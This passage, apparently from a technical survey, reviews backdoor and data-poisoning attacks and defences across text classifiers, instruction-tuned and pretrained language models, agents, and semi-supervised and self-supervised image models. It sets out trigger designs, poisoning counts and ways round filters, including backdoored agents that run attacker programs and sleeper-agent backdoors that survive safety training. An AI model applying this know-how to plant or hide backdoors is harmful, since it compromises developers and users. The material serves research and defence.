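A defender can also screen the text itself before it reaches the classifier. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed to find trigger words by the damage they do to a sentence's fluency. The measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word predictable from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(word i | earlier words))

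where n is the number of words. The filter computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence, then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity p_i of what remains. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives the suspicion score of word i as

f_i = p₀ − p_i

Suppose a sentence containing a meaningless letter pair has a perplexity of 300. Deleting the letter pair lowers the perplexity to 80, which gives the pair a score of 220. Deleting an ordinary word instead raises the perplexity to 310, which gives that word a score of −10. The filter removes words whose scores exceed a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

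This filter works best against a single rare word. An attacker can weaken it by inserting several, because the sentence remains odd after the filter deletes any one of them. *UOR* (2023) suggests that its own attack, which repeats its triggers, resisted the filter for this reason. Dai and Chen's trigger should also be harder to catch, since each word in the inserted sentence fits its neighbours. A company name in a natural position may not raise the perplexity much either.

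Another check, *RAP* (2021), does not depend on fluency. As *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes it, the defender constructs a small word-based change that sharply lowers the classifier's output probability on clean texts. The same change should barely affect the probability on a triggered text, for much the same reason as in STRIP. In tests on sentiment and toxicity, RAP detected triggered texts better than earlier checks on incoming text and needed much less computation.

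### Sentence structure as a trigger

An attacker can rewrite the whole sentence instead of inserting words into it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a grammatical structure as the trigger: a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. "Nobody laughed at the jokes" might become "when the jokes came, nobody laughed". A paraphrasing program rewrites each sentence to fit the structure. The program handles 20 common structures, and Qi and colleagues chose the one rarest in the victim's training data so that the model would link it firmly to the target label. They also discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had a very high perplexity, which a defender could detect with a fluency filter.

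Qi and colleagues attacked an LSTM and BERT trained to classify film reviews (SST-2, with 6,920 training sentences), offensive language (OLID, 11,916) and news topics (AG's News, 108,000). They reported that the structural trigger had an attack success rate above 90%, and close to 100% at best, comparable to inserted triggers. One defence cut the success rate of inserted triggers to about 50%, but the structural trigger's rate stayed above 90%.

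This trigger required a lot of poisoned data, however. Qi and colleagues chose the poisoning rate that gave the highest ASR while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, which was 20% of the training set. For BERT models that the victim would fine-tune again on clean data, they used 30%. Twenty per cent of the news dataset is 21,600 articles, whereas Dai and Chen needed only 100 or 200 reviews. Someone selling a finished dataset could poison that much of it, but an outsider contributing to a shared one probably could not.

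A sentence structure is also easier to use by accident than a string of letters, because people who know nothing of the backdoor sometimes begin a sentence with "when". A paraphrase can also lose part of the original meaning, which may inflate the ASR, as Shen and colleagues showed for writing styles.

Rewriting a text in another style similarly evades fluency filters, according to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025). A subtler attack substitutes words in the original sentence. In *Turn the Combination Lock* (2021), the trigger is a combination of substitutions learned during training. The attack has an ASR of nearly 100% and is hard for both defences and human readers to notice. Fluency filters therefore catch clumsy additions but offer little protection against an attacker with a good paraphrasing or substitution tool.

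### Poisoned instructions

General language models now do many tasks that once needed a separate classifier. For example, a user can ask in plain words whether a review is positive, and the model writes the answer. Developers prepare a model for this by instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on a large collection of written requests paired with good answers. Anyone who contributes to that collection may be able to plant a backdoor in the model.

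*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied this route. It found that 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a T5 language model treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative, according to a summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The attack resembles Kurita and colleagues' company-name example, but the attacker only has to supply data, not change the weights.

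Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor depends on the size of the fine-tuning set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. It behaved normally on all requests without a trigger and on 93% of those with a similar but wrong trigger.

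Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when a trigger appeared. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. With the 1,000-example dataset, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the learning rate by a factor of 16.

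### The study of 250 documents

During pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the public web. In earlier experiments on poisoning this stage, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the collection, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents to poison a larger model.

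Souly and colleagues, working at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

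Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output over 300 test prompts. An increase above 50 indicated noticeably damaged text.

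The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The next table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need for a fixed share of 0.1%, assuming an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model size | Training text | Documents for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
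| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. The trigger does not occur in the clean text, so adding more clean text does not contradict the link between the trigger and gibberish, much as in Manoj and Blum's proof for linear classifiers. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

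"Near-constant" accurately describes the number of poisoned documents needed across model sizes. The experiments tried only three counts, so the final results would also fit a requirement that rose from just over 100 documents for small models to just under 250 for large ones. That rise would still be far smaller than the 20-fold increase expected if the attack needed a fixed share of the training data. The course of training also supports the description, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

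Souly and colleagues also checked the result on a different behaviour. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

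### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish is a nuisance rather than a serious harm, but Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be measured only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, because a freshly pretrained model will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger. The fine-tuning experiments did involve harmful answers, but in those the attacker poisoned the final stage of training, which is harder for outsiders to reach than the web.

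The study also did not establish that its pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples lowered the attack success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer may not know what that behaviour is.

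Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which pretraining backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived, but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They also cite *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that the backdoors persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

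Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during pretraining and followed it through to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would find it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in an ordinary request.

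With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the company-name trigger had an attack success rate of 92.7% in the largest finished agent, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. The rare string had rates of 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively. The agents did not issue the malicious command on a standard set of clean tasks, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models.

These rates are not comparable to the others in this section. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. An average chance of as little as 8% per attempt could produce a rate of 92.7%. This way of counting is reasonable for an agent that will meet the trigger repeatedly, but a backdoor with this rate is less reliable than one with the same rate in Dai and Chen's classifier would be.

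The ASR was low immediately after pretraining and rose when clean training taught the models to follow instructions. Before that training, the models had not learned the format of a conversation, so they could not show the behaviour in one. The ASR also depended on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. For the company-name trigger in the largest model, documents that imitated a conversation with the agent gave an ASR of only 3.2%, while documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact, gave 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a pattern of response more easily than a belief about which action a situation requires.

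The study does not extend the finding about 250 documents to harmful actions. All its models trained on the same amount of text, so it cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text. A poisoning rate of 0.1% corresponded to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the rare string's ASR in the largest agent was 1.4% in a single run. At a rate 20 times higher, it was 0.8%, so these small figures are noisy. A trace of the backdoor seems to survive, but the results do not show that a few hundred documents would give an attacker dependable control.

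### Looking for backdoors in language models

Searching a trained language model for a trigger is harder than searching an image classifier. Neural Cleanse can adjust pixels gradually, but a word can't be changed gradually into another. Souly and colleagues describe PICCOLO, a 2022 scanner that gets around this by making the model differentiable, so that small adjustments have measurable effects, and then searching over a distribution of words for likely triggers. Such a search still needs a target output. It can try each of a classifier's labels in turn, but a model that writes free text has no short list of outputs to try.

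Attempts to remove backdoors without finding the trigger have so far concentrated on classification. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its method on rare words, a fixed phrase and the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*, with 10% of the samples outside the target class poisoned. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* uses that structure and a style trigger. Success on these tests would be relevant to someone running a sentiment or toxicity classifier, but it would be little evidence that the methods work on a backdoor that entered during pretraining through a tiny share of the text and produces an action instead of a label.

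Filtering the pretraining text may work against the gibberish attack, since hundreds of random tokens have an extremely high perplexity. Hu and colleagues use prose documents, which lack this sign, and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky operations. These checks do not require knowing the trigger, which helps when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the agent needs for its work.

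## Semi-supervised learning: poisoning the unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many more unlabelled ones. This saves money because people have to supply labels, while anyone can collect unlabelled pictures from the web almost for free. An attacker can poison the unlabelled data just by putting pictures where the developer will collect them, and probably nobody will look at them closely. However, the attacker can't give those pictures any label, not even a correct one.

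### How FixMatch labels its own data

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple and accurate algorithm of this kind. The algorithm makes two altered versions of each unlabelled picture u. For the lightly altered version w(u), it may flip the picture left to right and shift it by up to an eighth of its width or height. For the heavily altered version s(u), it applies several randomly chosen distortions and then blanks out a patch.

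The network first classifies w(u). If its highest probability is at least 0.95, the corresponding class becomes the picture's pseudo-label, and the network then trains to give the same answer for s(u). Researchers call this consistency training, because the network learns to answer consistently when the picture changes. Write q for the network's probabilities on w(u), ŷ for the class with the highest one, and p(y | x) for the probability it gives to label y on input x. Training minimises

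average of −log p(y | w(x)) over the labelled pictures
+ λ × average of [1 if max q ≥ τ, otherwise 0] × (−log p(ŷ | s(u))) over the unlabelled pictures

where τ is the confidence threshold of 0.95 and λ, which Sohn and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the unlabelled part. Few predictions reach the threshold early in training, so the network learns mainly from the labelled pictures at first and brings in the others as it grows more confident. With 250 labelled pictures, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 40, or four per class, it still reached 88.6%.

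Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.96 to "cat" for a picture of a dog. The pseudo-label becomes "cat", and the second term trains the network to answer "cat" for distorted versions of the picture too, which reinforces the mistake. An attacker who can design pictures that cause such mistakes doesn't need to falsify labels, because the algorithm produces the false labels and trains on them.

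### A chain of blended pictures

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) used this weakness to make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because it has no trigger.

The attacker starts from a labelled picture a that already has the wanted label, say a bird, and the victim picture b, say a truck. They add a series of blends to the unlabelled data:

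(1 − α) a + α b, for values of α from 0 to 1

The network soon learns to label *a* as a bird, since *a* is in the labelled set. The next blend looks almost the same, so the network labels it "bird" too and, once confident enough, trains on that label. The label then spreads from blend to blend until it reaches *b*. In a run that Carlini tracked, the network began to classify *a* correctly after ten passes through the data, and the label reached *b* after about 80.

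The chain breaks if neighbouring blends are too far apart. Carlini compared eleven ways of spacing them and had most success with about three times as many blends near a as near b. With 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned (about 50 pictures on CIFAR-10), the attack succeeded against FixMatch in seven of eight runs with this spacing and four of eight with even spacing. Across three algorithms and three datasets, it succeeded in 67% of runs at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and in 91% at 0.5%. The poisoning did not reduce the networks' accuracy on other pictures.

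Eight runs per setting is a small number, but each FixMatch run took 20 hours on a graphics processor. Carlini also trained 1,600 networks on half the data for a quarter of the usual time, and the attack succeeded in 51% of cases. It succeeded in about 85% of attempts when the target label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% when it was "horse".

Carlini's most worrying finding is that more accurate algorithms were easier to poison. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three recent algorithms, FixMatch, MixMatch and UDA, but rarely against four older ones whose accuracy was at best about 60%. When he made the recent algorithms less accurate by using a smaller network and less training, the attack succeeded less often against them too. He suggests that better algorithms extract more from the unlabelled data, including the poison. He concedes that he developed the attack mainly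 on recent algorithms, which may have suited it to them.

However, more labels can make a network both more accurate and safer. When Carlini used MixMatch with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images instead of 40, the attack succeeded in one of eight runs instead of five of eight. For FixMatch, it succeeded in seven of eight runs with either number of labels.

An attacker who knows none of the labelled pictures has a harder task. A blend in the middle of the chain may cross the confidence threshold first, and its label, often neither bird nor truck, then spreads in both directions. Carlini added extra chains to stabilise the label of the starting picture, and about half of the attempts produced the intended label at a poisoning rate of 1%.

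A program can easily find simple blends, because they lie on a straight line between two other pictures. This check doesn't work if the attacker uses an image generator to make a more natural-looking chain, so Carlini proposed a defence that watches the training process instead. If picture u influences picture v, a change in the network's prediction for u should be followed by a similar change for v. Write d_u(k) for the change in the prediction for u during pass k through the data. The defence scores each pair by roughly

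sum over k of ‖d_u(k) − d_v(k + 1)‖²

A low score means that v closely follows u. Each blend depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain, while an ordinary picture depends a little on many others. When Carlini averaged each picture's score over the five others it was most closely tied to, ordinary pictures scored about 0.02 and every poisoned picture scored below 0.0002. The developer can remove the low-scoring pictures and train again, which doubles the computation needed for training. The ordinary pictures that came closest to removal were near-duplicates, which were not needed for training. Carlini expected later attackers to find a way around this defence.

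### Why earlier triggers fail

A backdoor has to work on any picture that carries the trigger, so the attacker needs the network to give the target label to a whole group of poisoned pictures. Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DeHiB*, tried to do this with adversarial perturbations, the small computed changes used in evasion attacks. The attacker trains a network on the victim's labelled data, uses it to alter pictures of various classes until that network classifies them as the target class, and then adds the trigger. If the victim's network makes the same mistake, it gives every poisoned picture the target label. Yan and colleagues reported that this worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

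Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2023), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, retested DeHiB on CIFAR-10 with five semi-supervised algorithms, poisoning 0.2% of the whole training set. Its ASR was between 11% and 36% when the attacker had the victim's labelled pictures, and about 1% when the attacker had to use other pictures from CIFAR-10. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy would give the target label to about 1% of pictures by mistake, so the attack had almost no effect in the second case. Poisoning 10% of the training set did not help the attack.

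Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that adversarial perturbations are fragile. Once the algorithm shifts or distorts a perturbed picture of a truck, the network no longer assigns it to the target class. The poisoned pictures then get many different pseudo-labels, and because the trigger appears with all of these labels, the network learns to ignore it.

They concluded that the attacker should poison only pictures that really belong to the target class, as in the clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers. But existing clean-label attacks also failed. The next table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 of two of them and of the grid trigger that Shejwalkar and colleagues designed. In the first two columns of figures, the network learned from true labels. The poisoning rate was 0.2% of the training set, except for the small patches in those two columns, where it was 5%.

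| Trigger | True labels | True labels, heavy distortion | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches | 83.4% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Narcissus (adversarial pattern) | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Grid over the whole picture | 99.8% | 88.9% | 88.1% |

Heavy distortion is enough to defeat the patches because it often crops or covers them. The failure of Narcissus needs a different explanation, because that attack survives heavy distortion when the labels are supplied. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that its pattern stops the network from giving the poisoned pictures the target label. This fits the table but is a little surprising, since the pictures belong to the target class and the pattern should make them look more typical of it.

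### A grid over the whole picture

The grid trigger is a faint pattern that repeats across the whole picture, so any part that survives the distortion still contains it. The attacker adds it to pictures of the target class, say horses, and puts them among the unlabelled data. The network first learns from clean labelled pictures what a horse looks like and correctly labels the poisoned pictures as horses. It then trains on them and learns to associate the grid with horses, because the grid is a simpler clue than the horse's shape. Shejwalkar and colleagues followed FixMatch through training and found that the ASR rose soon after the poisoned pictures received the target label.

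Turner and colleagues found that adding a trigger to otherwise unaltered pictures of the target class hardly worked in ordinary training, because a network learns little from a picture it already recognises. FixMatch probably removes this obstacle by taking the pseudo-label from a lightly altered version of the picture and measuring the loss on a heavily altered one. If the network gives "horse" a probability of 0.97 on the first and 0.4 on the second, the push towards "horse" is 20 times as strong as it would be on the lightly altered version (0.6 against 0.03). In the heavily altered version, the horse is also hard to make out but the grid is still visible.

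Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the grid on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (a set made for semi-supervised learning, with 100,000 unlabelled pictures). They poisoned 0.2% of the whole training set, or 0.1% for UDA on CIFAR-10, and measured the ASR on test pictures from outside the target class.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
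| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, and in some cases it rose slightly. The attack needed only 100 poisoned pictures for each CIFAR dataset. That is 2% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but 20% in CIFAR-100, which may be why the attack worked so well on CIFAR-100.

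The attack's success also depended on the target class. Against FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the grid worked less well when the target was birds or cats. The network often misclassified these, so it gave fewer of the poisoned pictures the target label. The grid also worked less well for frogs and ships, with an ASR of about 65%, although the network recognised both classes well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the network can learn them without the grid.

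The attack was most reliable when 0.2% to 0.4% of the training set was poisoned. Above that, some poisoned pictures got other labels, so the network was again trained on the trigger with conflicting labels.

The attacker in these experiments knows the task and the learning algorithm but not the network's design or its training data. However, Shejwalkar and colleagues took their poisoned pictures from the benchmark datasets, so they did not really test an attacker who has to find similar pictures elsewhere. Feng, Qian and colleagues (2023) also studied an attacker without inside knowledge in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*.

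### Pictures that are hard to label

The trigger doesn't have to cover the whole picture if the attacker can poison more pictures. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) used the conspicuous four-corner trigger from Turner and colleagues. The attack poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 pictures from the target class, or 1% of the training set, and FixMatch was given 250 labelled pictures. With no other change to the poisoned pictures, the average ASR was 73.7%, compared with 32.9% for a network trained on true labels. This supports the idea that FixMatch makes clean-label poisoning easier.

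Connor and Emanuele then made the poisoned pictures harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues had done. A moderate distortion raised the ASR to 93.6% for FixMatch and 82.6% for ordinary training. A strong distortion helped the attacker further in ordinary training, where the label stays fixed. The same distortion made the attack fail against FixMatch, because FixMatch gave most of the poisoned pictures pseudo-labels from other classes. Blending the target-class pictures with pictures from other classes gave similar results and required only a few pictures instead of a trained network.

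The attacker seems to need many pictures that the network labels correctly, plus a few that confuse it. In one experiment, the attack became slightly more effective when Connor and Emanuele used strongly distorted pictures for 25 of the 500, but it failed when they used 125.

They also found that the backdoor formed suddenly. The ASR stayed low for much of the training and then rose rapidly, as the network switched nearly all the poisoned pictures to the target label, including some it had confidently placed in another class. Once the network begins to link the trigger with the target label, the trigger makes it more likely to give the remaining poisoned pictures that label. Connor and Emanuele suggest that a defender could remove pictures whose pseudo-labels change rapidly during training.

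### Defences

Some standard defences are poorly suited to semi-supervised learning. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for odd pictures among those with the same training label, which unlabelled pictures lack. Methods that repair a trained network require clean data, but a developer with plenty of trusted labelled data would have less reason to use semi-supervised learning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested five defences against the grid trigger, including fine-tuning on the clean labelled pictures and fine-pruning. NAD (neural attention distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the network and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. During training, ABL (anti-backdoor learning) flags pictures whose loss falls unusually fast and trains the network to unlearn them. The table gives results for FixMatch.

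| Defence | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR | SVHN: clean accuracy | SVHN: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 88.1% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.9% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.7% | 82.6% | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| NAD | 88.4% | 64.0% | 82.3% | 92.1% |
| ABL | 93.2% | 89.3% | 94.0% | 97.1% |

NAD did best on CIFAR-10, but it lowered clean accuracy by five points and still left an attack success rate of 64%. The shortage of clean data probably explains part of these poor results, since FixMatch had only 100 labelled pictures on each dataset. ABL, however, failed because heavy distortion keeps the loss on poisoned pictures about as high as on clean ones, so they don't stand out.

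The fifth defence, STRIP, caught over 90% of triggered pictures for FixMatch on SVHN, where the ASR was 97%, but failed in three other cases with ASRs between 80% and 90%. It was therefore worse at detecting the less reliable backdoors.

Later defences are designed for semi-supervised learning. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) cleans the unlabelled pictures before training, so that the network never learns from an intact trigger. It targets repetitive patterns such as the grid, so its results may not carry over to a trigger like the four corner patches. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) combines a blurring filter with two changes to training. One of these changes uses complementary labels, which name a class that a picture does not belong to. The paper reports that the average ASR across several attacks fell from 84.7% to 1.8%, a far better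 result than any of the five general defences achieved. However, an attacker who knows about the filter might choose a trigger that survives blurring.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that developers should stop using unlabelled data without inspecting it. Carlini points out that having people inspect all of it would cost about as much as labelling it, which would defeat the purpose of semi-supervised learning. A cheaper check by people could remove obviously wrong pictures, such as a crude blend of a bird and a truck, but they would probably keep an otherwise normal picture of a horse with a faint grid over it.

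## Self-supervised learning: backdoors in pre-trained encoders

Semi-supervised algorithms such as FixMatch still need a few labelled pictures, but self-supervised learning trains its main network, the encoder, without any. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Other developers later build classifiers on these feature vectors using small labelled sets of their own, so a single backdoored encoder can affect many classifiers.

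An attacker can plant a backdoor by putting poisoned pictures where the encoder's developer will collect them, or by publishing an encoder that already contains the backdoor. Nobody is likely to notice the poisoned pictures. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) mention an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram pictures and are sure that nobody checked every picture.

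### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning, a leading form of self-supervised learning, trains the encoder to recognise two altered versions of the same picture. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, explain it using an algorithm called SimCLR. The algorithm applies random crops, blurs and similar changes to each picture twice, so a batch of N pictures becomes 2N views. For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

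−log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j) / τ) / sum over all views k except i of exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ) ]

Here z_i is a vector computed from the features of view i, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The constant τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

In a batch of three pictures, each view has one partner and four views of other pictures to compare with. If τ is 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.1 to all five, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the similarity to the partner to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.59. Some related algorithms, such as BYOL and SimSiam, pull partners together without pushing other pictures away.

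A developer uses the encoder to compute features for a few labelled pictures and trains a small classifier on those features, usually leaving the encoder unchanged. If the encoder gives all pictures of dogs similar features, the classifier can learn to recognise dogs from a few labelled examples.

The encoder trains without classes or pseudo-labels, so a poisoned picture cannot acquire a false label. An attacker who only supplies pictures has to make the encoder give triggered pictures similar representations to pictures of the target class, and rely on later classifiers to assign both to that class.

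### A patch on one category

Saha and colleagues pasted a small coloured square at random positions on pictures of one category in ImageNet-100, a set of 100 classes from ImageNet-1K. They poisoned about 650 pictures, which was half of the target category and 0.5% of the training set. They then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features, using clean labels for 1% of the data, and tested it on pictures with the square added.

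They repeated the experiment with ten pairs of target class and square, and counted how many pictures from other classes the classifier assigned to the target class. The ASRs in the table are their average counts divided by 4,950, the number of test pictures outside the target class.

| Training method | Matches two views | Clean accuracy with backdoor | ASR without backdoor | ASR with backdoor |
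|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Yes | 61.6% | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| MSF | Yes | 60.1% | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | Yes | 50.1% | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| MAE | No | 64.6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| RotNet | No | 20.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Jigsaw | No | 20.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The backdoor did not lower clean accuracy. Its success varied widely with the target and the square. For BYOL, the ASR was 74% when the target was "gas mask" but only 6% when it was "vacuum cleaner".

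Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the square is rigid. A dog can look different in two crops of a photograph, but the square looks almost the same, so detecting it is an easy way to match the crops. Since the square appears only on pictures of the target category, the encoder comes to associate it with that category.

The three methods that do not match views seem to support this. RotNet learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated, Jigsaw by putting shuffled pieces in order, and MAE by filling in hidden parts. The attack barely affected RotNet or Jigsaw, but their classifiers were only about 20% accurate, and an encoder that recognises the target category so poorly may fail to link the square to it for that reason alone. With ten times as many labels, their accuracy rose to 35–41%, but the square still had no effect.

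MAE is a better test because its classifier was the most accurate. Its ASR was only 1.7%, but Saha and colleagues retrained the whole MAE network on clean labels instead of adding a linear classifier, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened the backdoor.

Saha and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment with MoCo v2, where putting the square in only one of the two views reduced the ASR from 9.3% to 1.1%. Matching a dog with the square to the same dog without it probably teaches the encoder to ignore the square, which makes the two views more alike, rather than to associate it with dogs. The attack therefore seems to need the trigger in both views, as the hypothesis implies, although this experiment does not test whether the trigger's rigid shape matters.

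The attacker also has limited control over the final label. On ImageNet-1K, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler picture, or 0.1% of the training set. The classifier then labelled about 2% of triggered pictures from other classes as Rottweilers. Its five most common wrong labels, including Rottweiler, were all dog breeds. The trigger had moved the pictures' representations towards those of dogs in general, and the classifier then had to separate many similar breeds.

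### A trigger that survives cropping

A small patch is a poor trigger if both views must contain it, because random crops often remove it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called CTRL that avoids this problem. Its trigger is a faint repeating pattern across the whole picture, in the colour information that people notice least. Like the grid that Shejwalkar and colleagues used against FixMatch, it survives in almost any crop.

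The next table compares CTRL to a small patch, with 1% of the training set poisoned. Each range covers the algorithms SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam.

| Dataset | ASR of patch at random positions | ASR of CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2% to 53.1% | 61.9% to 85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% to 6.3% | 42.3% to 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5% to 10.2% | 20.4% to 39.2% |

These success rates include pictures that already belong to the target class, so an attack with no effect scores about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. A patch always placed in the same corner did no better. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 means poisoning the whole target class, which few attackers could do. With 0.1% of the images poisoned, CTRL's ASR against SimCLR was about 24% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100.

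Li and colleagues also report an ASR of 99% on CIFAR-10, but with a trigger five times as strong at test time as in training. For the results in the table, it was twice as strong. With equal strengths, the ASR was 36% in one experiment and 67% in another, although the settings were apparently the same.

To explain the attack, they assume that the encoder f mixes the features of a picture x with those of the trigger r:

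f(x with trigger) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

where α is the trigger's share of the features. Contrastive learning increases the similarity between two views of the triggered picture. If a plus sign marks the other view, that similarity is

(1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The terms in square brackets multiply the trigger's features by those of a target-class picture, so increasing their total makes the two sets of features more similar. Their weight, α(1 − α), is small when α is close to 0 or 1, which suggests that a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. In the experiments, strengthening the trigger in both training and testing first raised the ASR to 100% and then lowered it to zero, whereas in ordinary supervised training the ASR stayed near 100%.

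### False captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and training moves each picture's features closer to those of its caption and further from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify pictures without labelled examples by comparing a picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification.

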